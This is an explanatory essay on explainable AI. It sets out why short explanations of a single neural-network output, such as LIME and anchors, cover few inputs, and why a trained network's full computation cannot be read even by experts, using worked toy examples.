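# Why a simple explanation of one neural network output does not generalise, and why experts cannot read the network itself

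## What a network computes and what it means to explain an output

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. The input numbers, each called an input variable, may be the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application. The output numbers may stand for the name of an animal or a credit score. A training procedure, rather than a person, produces the rule that connects inputs to outputs by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside the network until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

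Such networks can be very accurate, but people have great trouble explaining what they do. One approach is to give a short reason for a single output, which may be sound for that case and useless for the next. Another is to set out the entire calculation, which holds for every input, but nobody can follow it. Knowing the subject does not seem to help much. A cardiologist who reads heart scans cannot interpret the calculations inside a network that does the same job. Researchers disagree about how strict the choice between these two approaches is, and some deny that anyone has to choose.

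### A network small enough to read

A neural network is built from units. A unit takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called its bias. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to the total, and the result is the unit's activation. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. A deep network has many layers.

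Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a network with two input variables, each of them either 0 (off) or 1 (on), which they credit to an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Its job is to output 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is on. The task sounds trivial, but Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simple kind then in use cannot do it. Two units in a middle layer and a third for the output are enough:

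h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs, so one can compute them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The unit h1 counts how many inputs are on. The unit h2 is 0 unless both are on, in which case its weight of −2 cancels h1's contribution. The inputs (1,0) and (0,1) produce the same pair of values in the middle layer, so the output cannot depend on which input was on. This is easy to see because someone chose the weights by hand as an illustration. In a real network, as Jurafsky and Martin stress, training sets the weights, and no one decides beforehand what any unit in the middle layer should represent.

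Suppose someone asks why the network gave 1 for the input (1,0). "Because x1 is on" is a natural and correct answer, since switching x1 off drops the output to 0. But the same answer fails for (1,1), where x1 is on and the output is 0. Switching x1 off there raises the output to 1. The direction of x1's effect depends on x2, so an explanation that mentions only x1 is incomplete. Adding a condition, "because x1 is on and x2 is off", makes the explanation correct, but it then fits only one of the four inputs. A better description, that the output is 1 only when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on, fits all four. That description is easy to find for this network, but it is far from obvious that one exists for a network with millions or billions of weights.

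### Generality, fidelity and complexity

A per-decision explanation, often called a local explanation in the literature, states why a network gave one particular output for one particular input. A global explanation should hold for all of a network's inputs. The two differ in generality, the range of inputs to which an explanation applies. Generality is usually measured by coverage, the share of inputs that fall under the explanation. Fidelity is how often the explanation agrees with what the network does on the inputs it covers. Complexity is how much a reader must take in to use the explanation, and a simple explanation is one with low complexity.

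If the four inputs are equally common, the candidates come out as follows.

| Explanation | What the reader takes in | Coverage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| If x1 is on, the output is 1 | one condition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| If x1 is on and x2 is off, the output is 1 | two conditions | 1/4 | 1 |
| The output is 1 if exactly one input is on, otherwise 0 | one phrase | 1 | 1 |
| The three formulas | seven non-zero weights | 1 | 1 |

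The figures depend on which inputs are counted. If the input (1,1) never came up in practice, the first rule would have perfect fidelity. The entry "one phrase" likewise depends on which conditions the reader can use. A reader limited to conditions on single inputs would need two rules of two conditions each to express the same thing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers have turned such properties into formulas, defines complexity by the mental effort an explanation demands, but finds that the formulas in use are essentially measures of size. Size is a reasonable measure of effort only if the reader knows the words in the explanation.

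Fidelity also has a stricter sense. NIST (2021), the American standards agency, asks that an explanation correctly reflect the process by which the system generates its output, and Subhash and colleagues define fidelity similarly. An explanation can match every output and still fail this test. "Exactly one input is on" matches every output of the small network, but no unit in it tests for "exactly one", because the network counts and then subtracts. Matching outputs is a weaker requirement and easier to check, since it only involves running the network.

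Both senses of fidelity compare an explanation with the network, so neither measures how well the network does its task. Engineers measure that as accuracy, by comparing the network's outputs with the true answers on data held back from training. Suppose the owner of the small network had wanted a 1 whenever *at least* one input is on. The network would be wrong about (1,1), and its accuracy would be three in four. The explanation "exactly one input is on" would still have perfect fidelity, because it matches the network on all four inputs, including the one the network gets wrong. "At least one input is on" would describe the task perfectly but match the network on only three of the four.

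The same thing happens with photographs. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI) (Buijsman, 2022) describes an image classifier that labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as "banana". When the shovel in the same picture was red or blue, the classifier labelled it correctly. "Because the picture is mostly yellow" may well be a faithful explanation of the wrong answer.

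The word "generalise" also has two meanings here. Räz (2024) explains in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that a network generalises well when it is accurate on examples it did not see in training. An explanation generalises when it also holds for other inputs to the same network. A network can generalise very well even when no short explanation of its outputs does.

### Why generality belongs to explanation

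Räz notes that philosophers have never settled on a single theory of scientific explanation, but the account that Buijsman calls the most popular requires an explanation of one output to fit more than that output. On this account, which comes from the philosopher James Woodward, explaining an outcome means giving a generalisation that connects it with the conditions it depended on. The generalisation must yield the right outcome both for the actual conditions and for at least one change in them that would have made the outcome different. An explanation therefore answers, in Woodward's phrase, what-if-things-had-been-different questions, or, as Woodward (1997) also puts it, locates what happened within a space of alternatives and shows what decides between them.

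Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate it with a plant whose height depends on the water and the fertiliser it receives:

height = a1 · water + a2 · fertiliser + unknown error

If the formula correctly gives how much taller the plant would have been with a litre more water, it explains something about the plant's height, even though it is not a law of nature. Adding the litre must be an intervention, which means changing the water and nothing else that could affect the plant. This takes a careful experiment with living plants, but it is quick with a network because anyone with access can change an input and run the calculation again.

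The account also shows why some true statements explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses the old example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills are irrelevant because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

By this standard, "because x1 is on" does explain the output for (1,0), but only barely. It correctly implies that the output would change if x1 were off, but it fails whenever x2 is on. "Exactly one input is on" still works when either input is switched. It is the deeper explanation, because for Hitchcock and Woodward depth depends largely on how wide a range of changes a generalisation holds under. The formulas also allow values between 0 and 1, and at (0.5, 0.5) the network's output is 1 although neither input is fully on. A still deeper explanation covers this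 case: the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, rising to 1 as the sum reaches 1 and falling back to 0 as it reaches 2. This is hardly longer than "exactly one input is on", so a deeper explanation is not always less simple.

Buijsman applies the account to the explanations that people now get from automated systems. The sentence "had your income been higher, we would have approved the loan" is a counterfactual, meaning that it describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. It contains no generalisation. He thinks it seems to explain something only because the applicant supplies a rule linking income to the size of the loan. That rule may be wrong, since a network's output need not vary smoothly or sensibly with income. Adding a rule to the counterfactual helps only if the rule covers both the original and the changed input. In one of his examples, a program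 explains a refusal by a rule for clerks under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and adds separately that an income above 900 would have led to approval. Neither statement covers an income of 850, so the applicant cannot tell what the program would decide in that case.

A statement needs some generality to be an explanation, because one that held for only a single input would merely restate the output. How much generality a reader should want is less clear. Hitchcock and Woodward admit that range and accuracy can compete, since a rough formula fitted to one kind of plant may predict its height better than a deep theory of plant growth does. They also insist that the relevant generality is over other possible states of the *same* system. Buijsman would extend it to other systems. He argues that when a classifier recognises a tench by the fingers of the angler holding it, the best explanation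 is that training data can contain misleading correlations, which applies to a great many networks. Both views may be right about explanation in general, but coverage, the share of one network's inputs for which an explanation holds, corresponds to Hitchcock and Woodward's notion.

If an explanation improves with every further what-if question it lets us answer, the best explanation of a network would seem to be its own weights, which let us answer all of them without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a general form of this objection to Franklin-Hall and Weslake: on Woodward's account, the most detailed description is always the best. Buijsman considers the extreme case, a table that pairs every possible input with the network's output, and argues that it explains badly because its variables are too specific. If a pigeon has been trained to peck at red things, we would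 rather hear that it pecked because the stimulus was red than because it was scarlet, and a table of pixel values is too specific in the same way. This seems right, but it helps only someone who can find the equivalent of "red" for a given network. It also leaves out how much a reader can hold in mind, so complexity has to be considered separately, and it depends on the reader.

### Three readers

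A person affected by a decision usually wants to know what counted against them and what they can do about it. European law now gives them some right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. According to *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, so the ruling excludes the full computation as an explanation for the person affected.

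Domain experts, such as physicians or chess masters, know the field in which people use the network. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, describes them as experts in that field who know little about AI, though some do know how networks work. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) found that others expect these experts to validate a system and rely on it in their work, even though they often lack basic knowledge of how such systems function. A physician needs an explanation that is accurate enough to act on and plain enough to pass on to a patient, and cannot easily give up either.

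The machine-learning engineer builds and repairs the network. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging and improving training data among the uses of explanations during development. Engineers can inspect any weight in the network, and they will accept a long explanation if it helps them find a fault. But they may know almost nothing about the subject the network is applied to, such as heart disease or credit.

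These are roles more than kinds of people. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people took the viewpoints of different roles at different times. They wanted both global explanations and explanations of single cases, preferably with links between them. People also differ in which errors they can tolerate. Subhash and colleagues point out that a loan applicant needs a short list of things to change, each of which works, whereas a scientist studying a network's predictions about proteins can weed out false leads and would mind far more about a missed one.

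The same two questions arise for all three. Why do explanations short enough to use cover so few inputs? And why does the complete computation, which covers every input exactly, not serve as an explanation? The second question is most pressing for the domain expert. A physician has many concepts for describing a patient, many of them far more useful than "exactly one input is on", but training does not require the network to compute with any of them.

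## The view that a simple explanation of one output must be narrow

Many of the people who build explanation methods think an explanation must be narrow to be understood, because a network's behaviour over all its inputs is too complicated for a short statement, while its behaviour around a single input may be simple enough. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, apply this idea to the decision boundary, the line or surface that separates inputs with one output from inputs with another. They write that the boundary may be arbitrarily complex as a whole, but that there is "a high chance" it is clear and simple close to any one input. They offer this as an intuition, and testing it requires a way to score explanations.

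### Explanations as predictors

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a network will respond to certain inputs. Suppose a network outputs +1 for pictures of robins. One rule about it is "the output is +1 exactly when the picture shows a robin". Anyone can try this on a collection of pictures and count the failures, so the rule has an error rate, just as the network does. (Here the two error rates are the same number, and the rule is no news to someone who already knew what the network was for.)

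Another of Fong and Vedaldi's rules is that rotating a picture leaves the output unchanged. If true, the rule applies to every picture and takes one line to state, but it doesn't specify what the output is. The rule is weaker if it covers only small rotations, and trivially true if it covers only a rotation of zero, so they would look for the largest angle up to which it holds. An explanation can therefore be short, accurate and general if the reader learns little from it, but the dispute is about rules that let the reader predict the output.

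Once errors can be counted, finding an explanation becomes an ordinary machine-learning problem. Fong and Vedaldi choose the rule Q that minimises

λ · R(Q) + (average error of Q on a sample of inputs)

The penalty R(Q) grows with the complexity of the rule, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. The penalty also keeps the rule from fitting the sample too closely, because explanations can overfit just as predictors can. In one test, Fong and Vedaldi looked for the smallest part of a picture whose deletion would stop an image classifier from recognising the object. For a picture of a cup, a naive search found fine swirls along the rim. The swirls fooled the classifier but revealed nothing about how it handles ordinary pictures of cups. They therefore shifted the deleted region at random and forced its outline to be smooth, reasoning that an explanation, like any predictor,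 should "generalize as much as possible".

How far a local explanation can generalise depends on the shape of the function it describes. The simplest one, for a network f and an input x0, comes from calculus:

f(x) ≈ f(x0) + ∇f(x0) · (x − x0)

The gradient ∇f(x0) lists how fast the output changes with each input variable at x0. If f multiplies each input variable by a fixed number and adds up the results, the gradient is the same everywhere, so an explanation of one output applies to all of them. A network of ReLU units behaves like such a sum only within separate regions of its inputs, and the multipliers change at the borders between regions. The two-input network described earlier has one such border, where its inputs sum to 1. The output rises with x1 on one side of this border and falls with x1 on the other, so the explanation "the output goes up with x1" is correct on only one side.

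This supports the intuition about neighbourhoods, since almost every input to a ReLU network has a region around it where a linear explanation is perfect. But the region may be tiny, and the explanation has one number for every input variable, which means tens of thousands for a photograph. That is too many for a simple explanation, so a usable one has to drop most of them.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the best-known way of explaining one output simply. LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the network's behaviour near one input.

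LIME first redescribes the input in terms a person can read. For a text, these are the words it contains. For a photograph, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The input becomes a list of ones, each standing for a word or patch that is present. The program then makes several thousand altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random, runs every copy through the network, and records the outputs. Finally it fits a linear model to these results, in which copies that resemble the original count for more. Written out, the explanation of input x is the model g that minimises

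L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is its readable description. The squared term is the gap between the network's output and the surrogate's. D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original. The closeness factor π(z) is therefore 1 for an identical copy and shrinks towards 0 for distant ones, and σ controls how quickly it shrinks. The last term, Ω(g), measures the surrogate's complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set a hard limit on it by making Ω zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. They set K to 10 for photographs. Because finding the best K terms exactly is intractable, LIME picks them by an approximate method and then fits their coefficients.

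The three quantities from the previous section appear here as L, which measures fidelity, Ω, which measures complexity, and σ, which sets how wide a range of inputs the explanation should fit. The reader sees only the K coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues note that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity elsewhere, and that variables that matter a great deal overall may not matter locally, or vice versa. They add that if the network is strongly curved even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. One remedy is to use a more complex surrogate. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces LIME's single linear model with several joined together and reports that this reduces error by 32% on average, but the reader then has more pieces to follow.

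SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, also gives each input variable a positive or negative number for its contribution to one output, but it chooses and weights the altered inputs differently from LIME. Its explanations usually match the network exactly at the input being explained. However, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) found in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* that SHAP's explanations typically stay accurate over a much smaller region around that input than LIME's do.

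### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), published two years after LIME by the same three researchers, describes a case in which LIME misleads. A network that judged the tone of film reviews rated "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave the word "not" a positive coefficient. That is correct for this sentence, but a reader who applied it to a sentence containing "not good" would get the sign wrong, and the explanation includes no warning against this. The paper therefore proposes explanations that state where they apply. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the words 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the output is positive", and it covers only inputs that meet its conditions.

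Each rule A gets two scores, both based on altered copies of the input:

prec(A) = share of the copies satisfying A that get the same output as the original

cov(A) = share of all the copies that satisfy A

Precision is another name for fidelity, and coverage means the same as before, except that the inputs are altered copies. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Because the program estimates precision from a sample, they require only 95% confidence that a rule meets that threshold. The search starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten candidates with the highest estimated precision. The search always ends, because a rule that lists every detail of the input is always precise, though it covers almost nothing.

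Adding a condition can never widen a rule, so if a rule needs many conditions to be precise, its coverage falls. This is worst near the decision boundary. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a married blue-collar worker a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year. Almost any change to his record would have reversed the prediction. The anchor needed nine of the twelve items in the record, including his age bracket, race, schooling and country. They concede that it shows little except that the case was close.

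"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" measured coverage by simulating a user who applies each rule, called an anchor, wherever its conditions hold. For small neural networks, the average anchor covered 7.6% of cases in data on incomes, 16.6% in data on loans, and 1.1% in data on whether released prisoners were arrested again. Within those cases it was right 93 to 97% of the time. Several anchors together can cover more cases, but the user has more to read. For another type of model on the re-arrest data, a single anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half.

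These figures are weaker support than they seem for the view that short explanations of complex models are narrow, because the same experiment found low coverage for a simple model too. Logistic regression multiplies each input variable by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the whole model can be written down as a list of coefficients. Its anchors still covered only 10.7%, 28.6% and 6.8% of cases in the three datasets. The model's complexity cannot be the reason for this low coverage. A weighted sum is awkward to express in if-then rules, whatever computes it.

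Precision measured on altered copies can also be misleading, because those copies may not resemble anything the model will meet in use. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, built anchors for a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 5s, then checked them against images drawn from a statistical model of real digits. The rules were supposed to be at least 95% precise but averaged about 66%.

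### Shrinking the region

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the idea these methods share. Given a region of inputs, an error tolerance and a complexity limit, an explanation is any model within the complexity limit whose error on that region stays within the tolerance. All three can be adjusted, so one can ask what happens to the tolerance and the complexity limit when the region gets smaller.

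In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) tried this with a network they trained on half-moons, a standard toy problem in which two crescents of points interlock on a plane and the task is to tell which crescent a point belongs to. The boundary between the crescents is an S-shaped curve. They picked one point to explain, drew circles of four sizes around it, sampled 2,000 points inside each circle, and fitted a separate logistic regression to the network's outputs in each. In two dimensions, such a surrogate amounts to a straight line through the circle with a "yes" side and a "no" side.

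In the largest circle the straight line matched the curve poorly. Fidelity improved as the circle shrank and had more or less levelled off by the third size. The first input variable had a positive coefficient in the largest circle, so a higher value seemed to favour a "yes", but its coefficient was negative in the smaller circles. Each surrogate was the best straight-line summary of its own region, but someone told only that "the first variable counted in favour" could not know over what range that was true, or that a slightly different radius would have reversed it. Poyiadzi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 500 surrogates at each of many radii, and the sign still changed.

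Two more of their tests let complexity vary. On data arranged in circles, they used decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions, and did not limit their size. The trees got smaller as the region did. On medical data about diabetes, smaller regions generally allowed surrogates that were at least as accurate and had no more coefficients. They conclude that shrinking the region makes a better combination of fidelity and simplicity possible, but the surrogate then covers fewer inputs. They add that a surrogate for a very small region could be both accurate and simple but would probably not be much use.

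Their evidence comes from small problems, and their conclusion needs a qualification. If the explanation must match the network perfectly, a smaller region can only help, because a rule that is right everywhere in a region is right in every part of it. If it only has to match well on average, the errors may all fall in the part of the region that matters. Burger (2026) found this on the half-moons dataset in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. He chose 50 points where the network was undecided, fitted one surrogate around each using a broad cloud of altered inputs, and scored each surrogate at different distances from its point. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole cloud and 0.109 close to the point that the surrogate was meant to explain. Only 4% of the cloud lay that close, so the larger error there barely affected the average.

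Burger's result is compatible with the earlier one, because Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted a new surrogate for every radius, while Burger fitted one and examined it piece by piece. His points also all lay on the boundary, where a surrogate is hardest to fit. Still, his result means that a fidelity score is nearly meaningless unless the region it refers to is stated. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises users of local surrogates to report how they defined the neighbourhood and what share of test cases the surrogate fits acceptably.

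Dhurandhar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the largest box around an input in which an existing explanation stays within a set tolerance. One of their artificial tests shows how quickly this box can shrink as the number of input variables grows. Near the centre, the function is the sum of d input variables. The explanation gives each variable a coefficient of 0.75 instead of the true value of 1, which makes it off by a quarter of the sum. The tolerance is 0.25, so the explanation holds as long as the sum stays between −1 and 1. If every variable may move by up to w, the sum may move by up to d·w, so w can be at most 1/d. The explanation holds up to a distance of 1 with one variable, but only up to 0.0001 with 10,000 variables, because the same small error in each coefficient is added up over more variables.

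### Six out of ten

Half-moons and loan records are messy enough that it can be unclear what causes what. A cleaner example is a classifier that receives ten input variables, each on or off, and answers "yes" when at least six are on. Of the 1,024 possible inputs, 386 get a "yes". A network needs only two units in its middle layer to compute this. If s is the number of variables that are on, the output is ReLU(s − 5) − ReLU(s − 6), which is 0 when s is 5 or less and 1 when s is 6 or more.

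Consider why the input with variables 1 to 6 on and the other four off got a "yes". Suppose that the explanation must be a rule about individual variables, as an anchor is, and that all inputs are equally common.

| The answer is "yes" if these are on | Conditions | Inputs covered | Of these, truly "yes" | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 32 | 31 | 97% |
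| 1 to 4 | 4 | 64 | 57 | 89% |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 128 | 99 | 77% |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 256 | 163 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 512 | 256 | 50% |

The first rule is exact because its six variables determine the output. The other four can take any values, so the rule covers 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 inputs. Dropping the sixth condition doubles the coverage to 32 inputs and adds one error, the input in which only variables 1 to 5 are on. A rule with four conditions covers 64 inputs and is correct when at least two of the remaining six variables are on. One of the 64 inputs has none of those six on and six have only one, so the rule is correct for the other 57.

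The table shows a trade-off among simplicity, generality and accuracy, though people often describe it as a choice between the first two. Relaxing any one of the three makes the others easier to achieve. Shorter rules in the table cover more inputs but are less accurate. A short rule has to be narrow only if it must also be accurate, and here even the exact rule, which is the longest, covers under 2% of inputs. With the 0.95 threshold used for anchors, the rule to choose has five conditions and covers about 3%.

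An exact description of every "yes" in this vocabulary takes 210 rules. An exact rule that covers an input with exactly six variables on must name all six, because otherwise someone could switch off an unnamed one and the rule would still apply, although the answer would be "no". Each such input therefore needs its own rule, and there are 210 ways to choose six variables from ten. Near one input, a single rule is enough. For the input with only variables 1 to 6 on, the statement "yes if variables 1 to 6 are on, otherwise no" is right on that input and on the ten others that differ from it in one variable. Over all 1,024 inputs, the same statement is right 64% of the time.

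Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data, with a model that predicted income from 11 input variables. On average, a rule had to name 39% of the variables to guarantee the output. When they relaxed the guarantee to about 95%, naming 18% of the variables was enough in most cases, and the shorter rules also applied to a larger share of the population. The model was a collection of decision trees, so this trade-off is not limited to neural networks.

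How much coverage a simple explanation must give up depends on which inputs are common. If each of the ten variables were on 80% of the time, independently of the rest, the statement "the answer is always yes" would be right for 97% of inputs. That statement has no conditions and covers every input, but it would not help anyone understand one of the rare refusals.

LIME is no better here than the rules. Its text version only deletes words, so the equivalent here would switch variables 1 to 6 off in various combinations and never switch 7 to 10 on. The surrogate would have six equal coefficients and none for the other four. Switching variable 7 on would make up for the loss of any one of the first six, but a reader of the surrogate would naturally conclude that variable 7 is irrelevant.

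If rules can also use the word "count", the rule "the answer is yes if the count of variables that are on is at least six" covers all 1,024 inputs without error. It is shorter than any exact rule that doesn't use that word.

### Odd or even

With a different classifier there is no gradual trade at all. Let the answer be "yes" when the number of variables that are on is odd. Mathematicians call this property parity, and the two-input network described earlier computes it for two variables, since "exactly one is on" and "an odd number are on" then come to the same thing. Ten units in the middle layer are enough to do it for ten variables:

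output = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 9)

The output goes up to 1 and back down to 0 as s passes each whole number.

A rule that explains one "yes" by fixing nine of the ten variables covers two inputs, which differ only in the tenth. One is odd and the other even, so the rule is right half the time. The same holds for a rule that fixes fewer variables, or none, because odd and even inputs are equally common among those it covers. An exact rule therefore has to fix all ten variables and covers only one of the 1,024 inputs, so it merely repeats the case it was supposed to explain. Covering every "yes" takes 512 such rules. One can check this by counting, without the general impossibility theorems about explanation.

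A linear surrogate fitted to all the inputs at once does equally badly, because it gives every variable a coefficient of zero and predicts one half for every input. Even when each variable is on 80% of the time, "always odd" is right for only about half of the inputs. Yet the rule "the answer is yes if the count is odd" is complete, exact, and easy for a child to follow.

Parity is therefore the best example both for and against the view that an exact explanation of one output must be narrow. An explanation that may mention only individual variables has to give the value of every one, so it covers a single input, but if it may also use the word "parity", it can cover every input with the same output.

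### Which words an explanation may use

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME cannot explain a network that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", even though that description is simple. LIME explains an output in terms of patches of the picture, and the brown tint is in all of them. Its failure does not show that the network was doing something complicated.

There must be some limit on the new words an explanation can use. Otherwise, one could define "approvable" to mean "has whatever properties make this network output yes" and explain every approval with that single condition. The explanation would be short, general and never wrong, but it would also be empty.

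Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose one. They return to the pigeon that pecks at red things and suppose that it also pecks at yellow things. With a new word, "redow", meaning "red or yellow", one condition accounts for all its pecks. Most people would feel they had learnt nothing, because they could only tell whether something is redow by checking whether it is red and then whether it is yellow. But if the pigeon pecks at bright red, bright orange and bright yellow things, "bright" improves on the list, since brightness is a single quantity that one can measure directly.

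Their test for the difference uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job, which here is deciding whether a word applies to an input. A word fails the test if one can split its meaning into parts without making the total program longer. "Redow" fails because its program is just a program for red combined with a program for yellow. "Square" passes because dividing squares into large and small ones would take an extra line to say where large begins. "At least six are on" seems to pass for the same reason. The program for "approvable" would have to contain the network or something equivalent, so the apparent saving disappears once the definition counts towards the length.

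Kolmogorov complexity has serious drawbacks as a measure, which Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge. No algorithm can compute it in general. Its value also depends on the programming language, up to a fixed amount, and in an example with ten variables that amount could easily exceed the rest of the value. The test is more useful for explaining why some words feel like cheating than for ranking two candidate explanations of a real network.

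The view does explain why popular methods struggle with certain patterns. Lemeire and Buijsman give the example of a chessboard, where a decision tree that asks about rows and columns has to pick out the black squares one by one, while a short program can use the pattern. The colour of a square depends on whether its row number plus its column number is odd, so the chessboard is another example of parity. They make the same point about a network that recognises rectangles in images. The concept of a rectangle is simple, but expressing it as conditions on individual pixels would take an unreasonable amount of space.

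They also remark that "the pigeon pecked because something stimulated it" is normally a poor explanation, since it lumps together colours, food and tickling. But if someone studied the pigeon's brain and found that all three excite the same area, which then sets off the pecking, "something stimulating" would refer to one thing and the explanation would be good. The right vocabulary may therefore depend on what happens inside the system, and methods such as LIME and anchors look only at inputs and outputs.

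An observer who sees only the outputs may not even get a hint that the network is counting. With the six-out-of-ten classifier, switching on any of the ten variables makes a "yes" more likely by the same amount, which might suggest counting. Parity gives no such clue, because in a search that builds a rule one condition at a time, every candidate rule is right half the time until the search reaches the tenth condition. Someone who could inspect the ten-unit network would have a much better chance. Every weight on an input variable is 1, so each unit receives only the number of variables that are on. This makes the counting easy to see, but the weights are this simple because a person chose them.

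## The view that nobody can read a trained network

Anyone who has a trained network's file can look up every number in it and use a computer to calculate the output for any input. Philosophers call a system opaque when people can inspect all of it and still not understand it. Many of them think trained networks are opaque in this sense, even to experts.

### The network as its own explanation

The network itself is the most general and exact explanation of its outputs, but its variables are too specific, as Buijsman argued of the table of inputs and outputs. He adds that there are also too many of them to follow. More abstract variables would help with both problems. Under the definition he uses, variable A is more abstract than variable B if B determines A but A does not determine B. In the dragonfly picture, the pixel values determine whether there is a yellow shovel. The shovel fills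 most of the picture, so its colour determines whether the picture is mostly yellow. The reverse is not true in either case, and "mostly yellow" is one variable that replaces many thousands.

Buijsman's variables are inputs such as pixels, and he doesn't discuss weights. If we apply his definition to the inside of a network, the units in the middle layers count as more abstract than the inputs. In the two-input network described earlier, the input (1,0) determines that h1 is 1, but knowing that h1 is 1 doesn't determine which input was on. A deep network therefore has many abstract variables. But learning that unit 3,017 was active only helps someone who knows what makes that unit active.

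### Size

A person reading one weight per second without a break would need 11.6 days to read a million weights. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current interest in deep networks in 2012, has about 60 million, which would take 1.9 years. A billion weights would take almost 32 years, and many current networks have more than a billion.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested in 2018 that, to understand a model fully, a person should be able to take an input and the model's weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this for the two-input network, but not for AlexNet, which requires more calculations than its number of weights suggests because it applies many of them at hundreds of positions in the picture.

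Simpler kinds of model can also fail the test if they are large enough. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) borrows two terms from the philosopher John Zerilli. A model is intelligible if people can work out what its parts mean, and fathomable if they can see straight away how it gets from inputs to outputs. A collection of several hundred decision trees is intelligible, because every question in it is about something with a name, such as age or income, but nobody can fathom the whole collection. Duede thinks deep networks are neither intelligible nor fathomable.

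A calculation can also be too long to follow and still be well understood. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Their program checked 1,834 basic maps and ran for over a month, so no human could verify all its steps. But Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program was doing with each map, because it did what they would have done by hand. Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned from examples to tell which maps need only four colours, and has never made a mistake. It might check the 1,834 maps in a minute, but nobody could say how it judged any of them.

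The number of weights can mislead in the same way, because size is a serious obstacle to reading a network only if the network has no much shorter description. The network that answers "yes" when at least six of ten inputs are on has two middle units and 20 weights on its inputs, all equal to 1. A version that follows the rule "at least half of a million inputs are on" also needs only two middle units, but has 2 million such weights. Reading them at one per second would take 23 days, but that one rule describes the network completely.

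### What the weights have to contain

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to think that many networks have no simple explanation. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of importance can never lose. Nobody has found a short way to judge a position in Go, and any small set of rules leaves out much of what would help a player improve. Writers of Go manuals have long tried to reduce the game to principles, mostly without success. A network that plays Go well must contain something about as complicated as Go.

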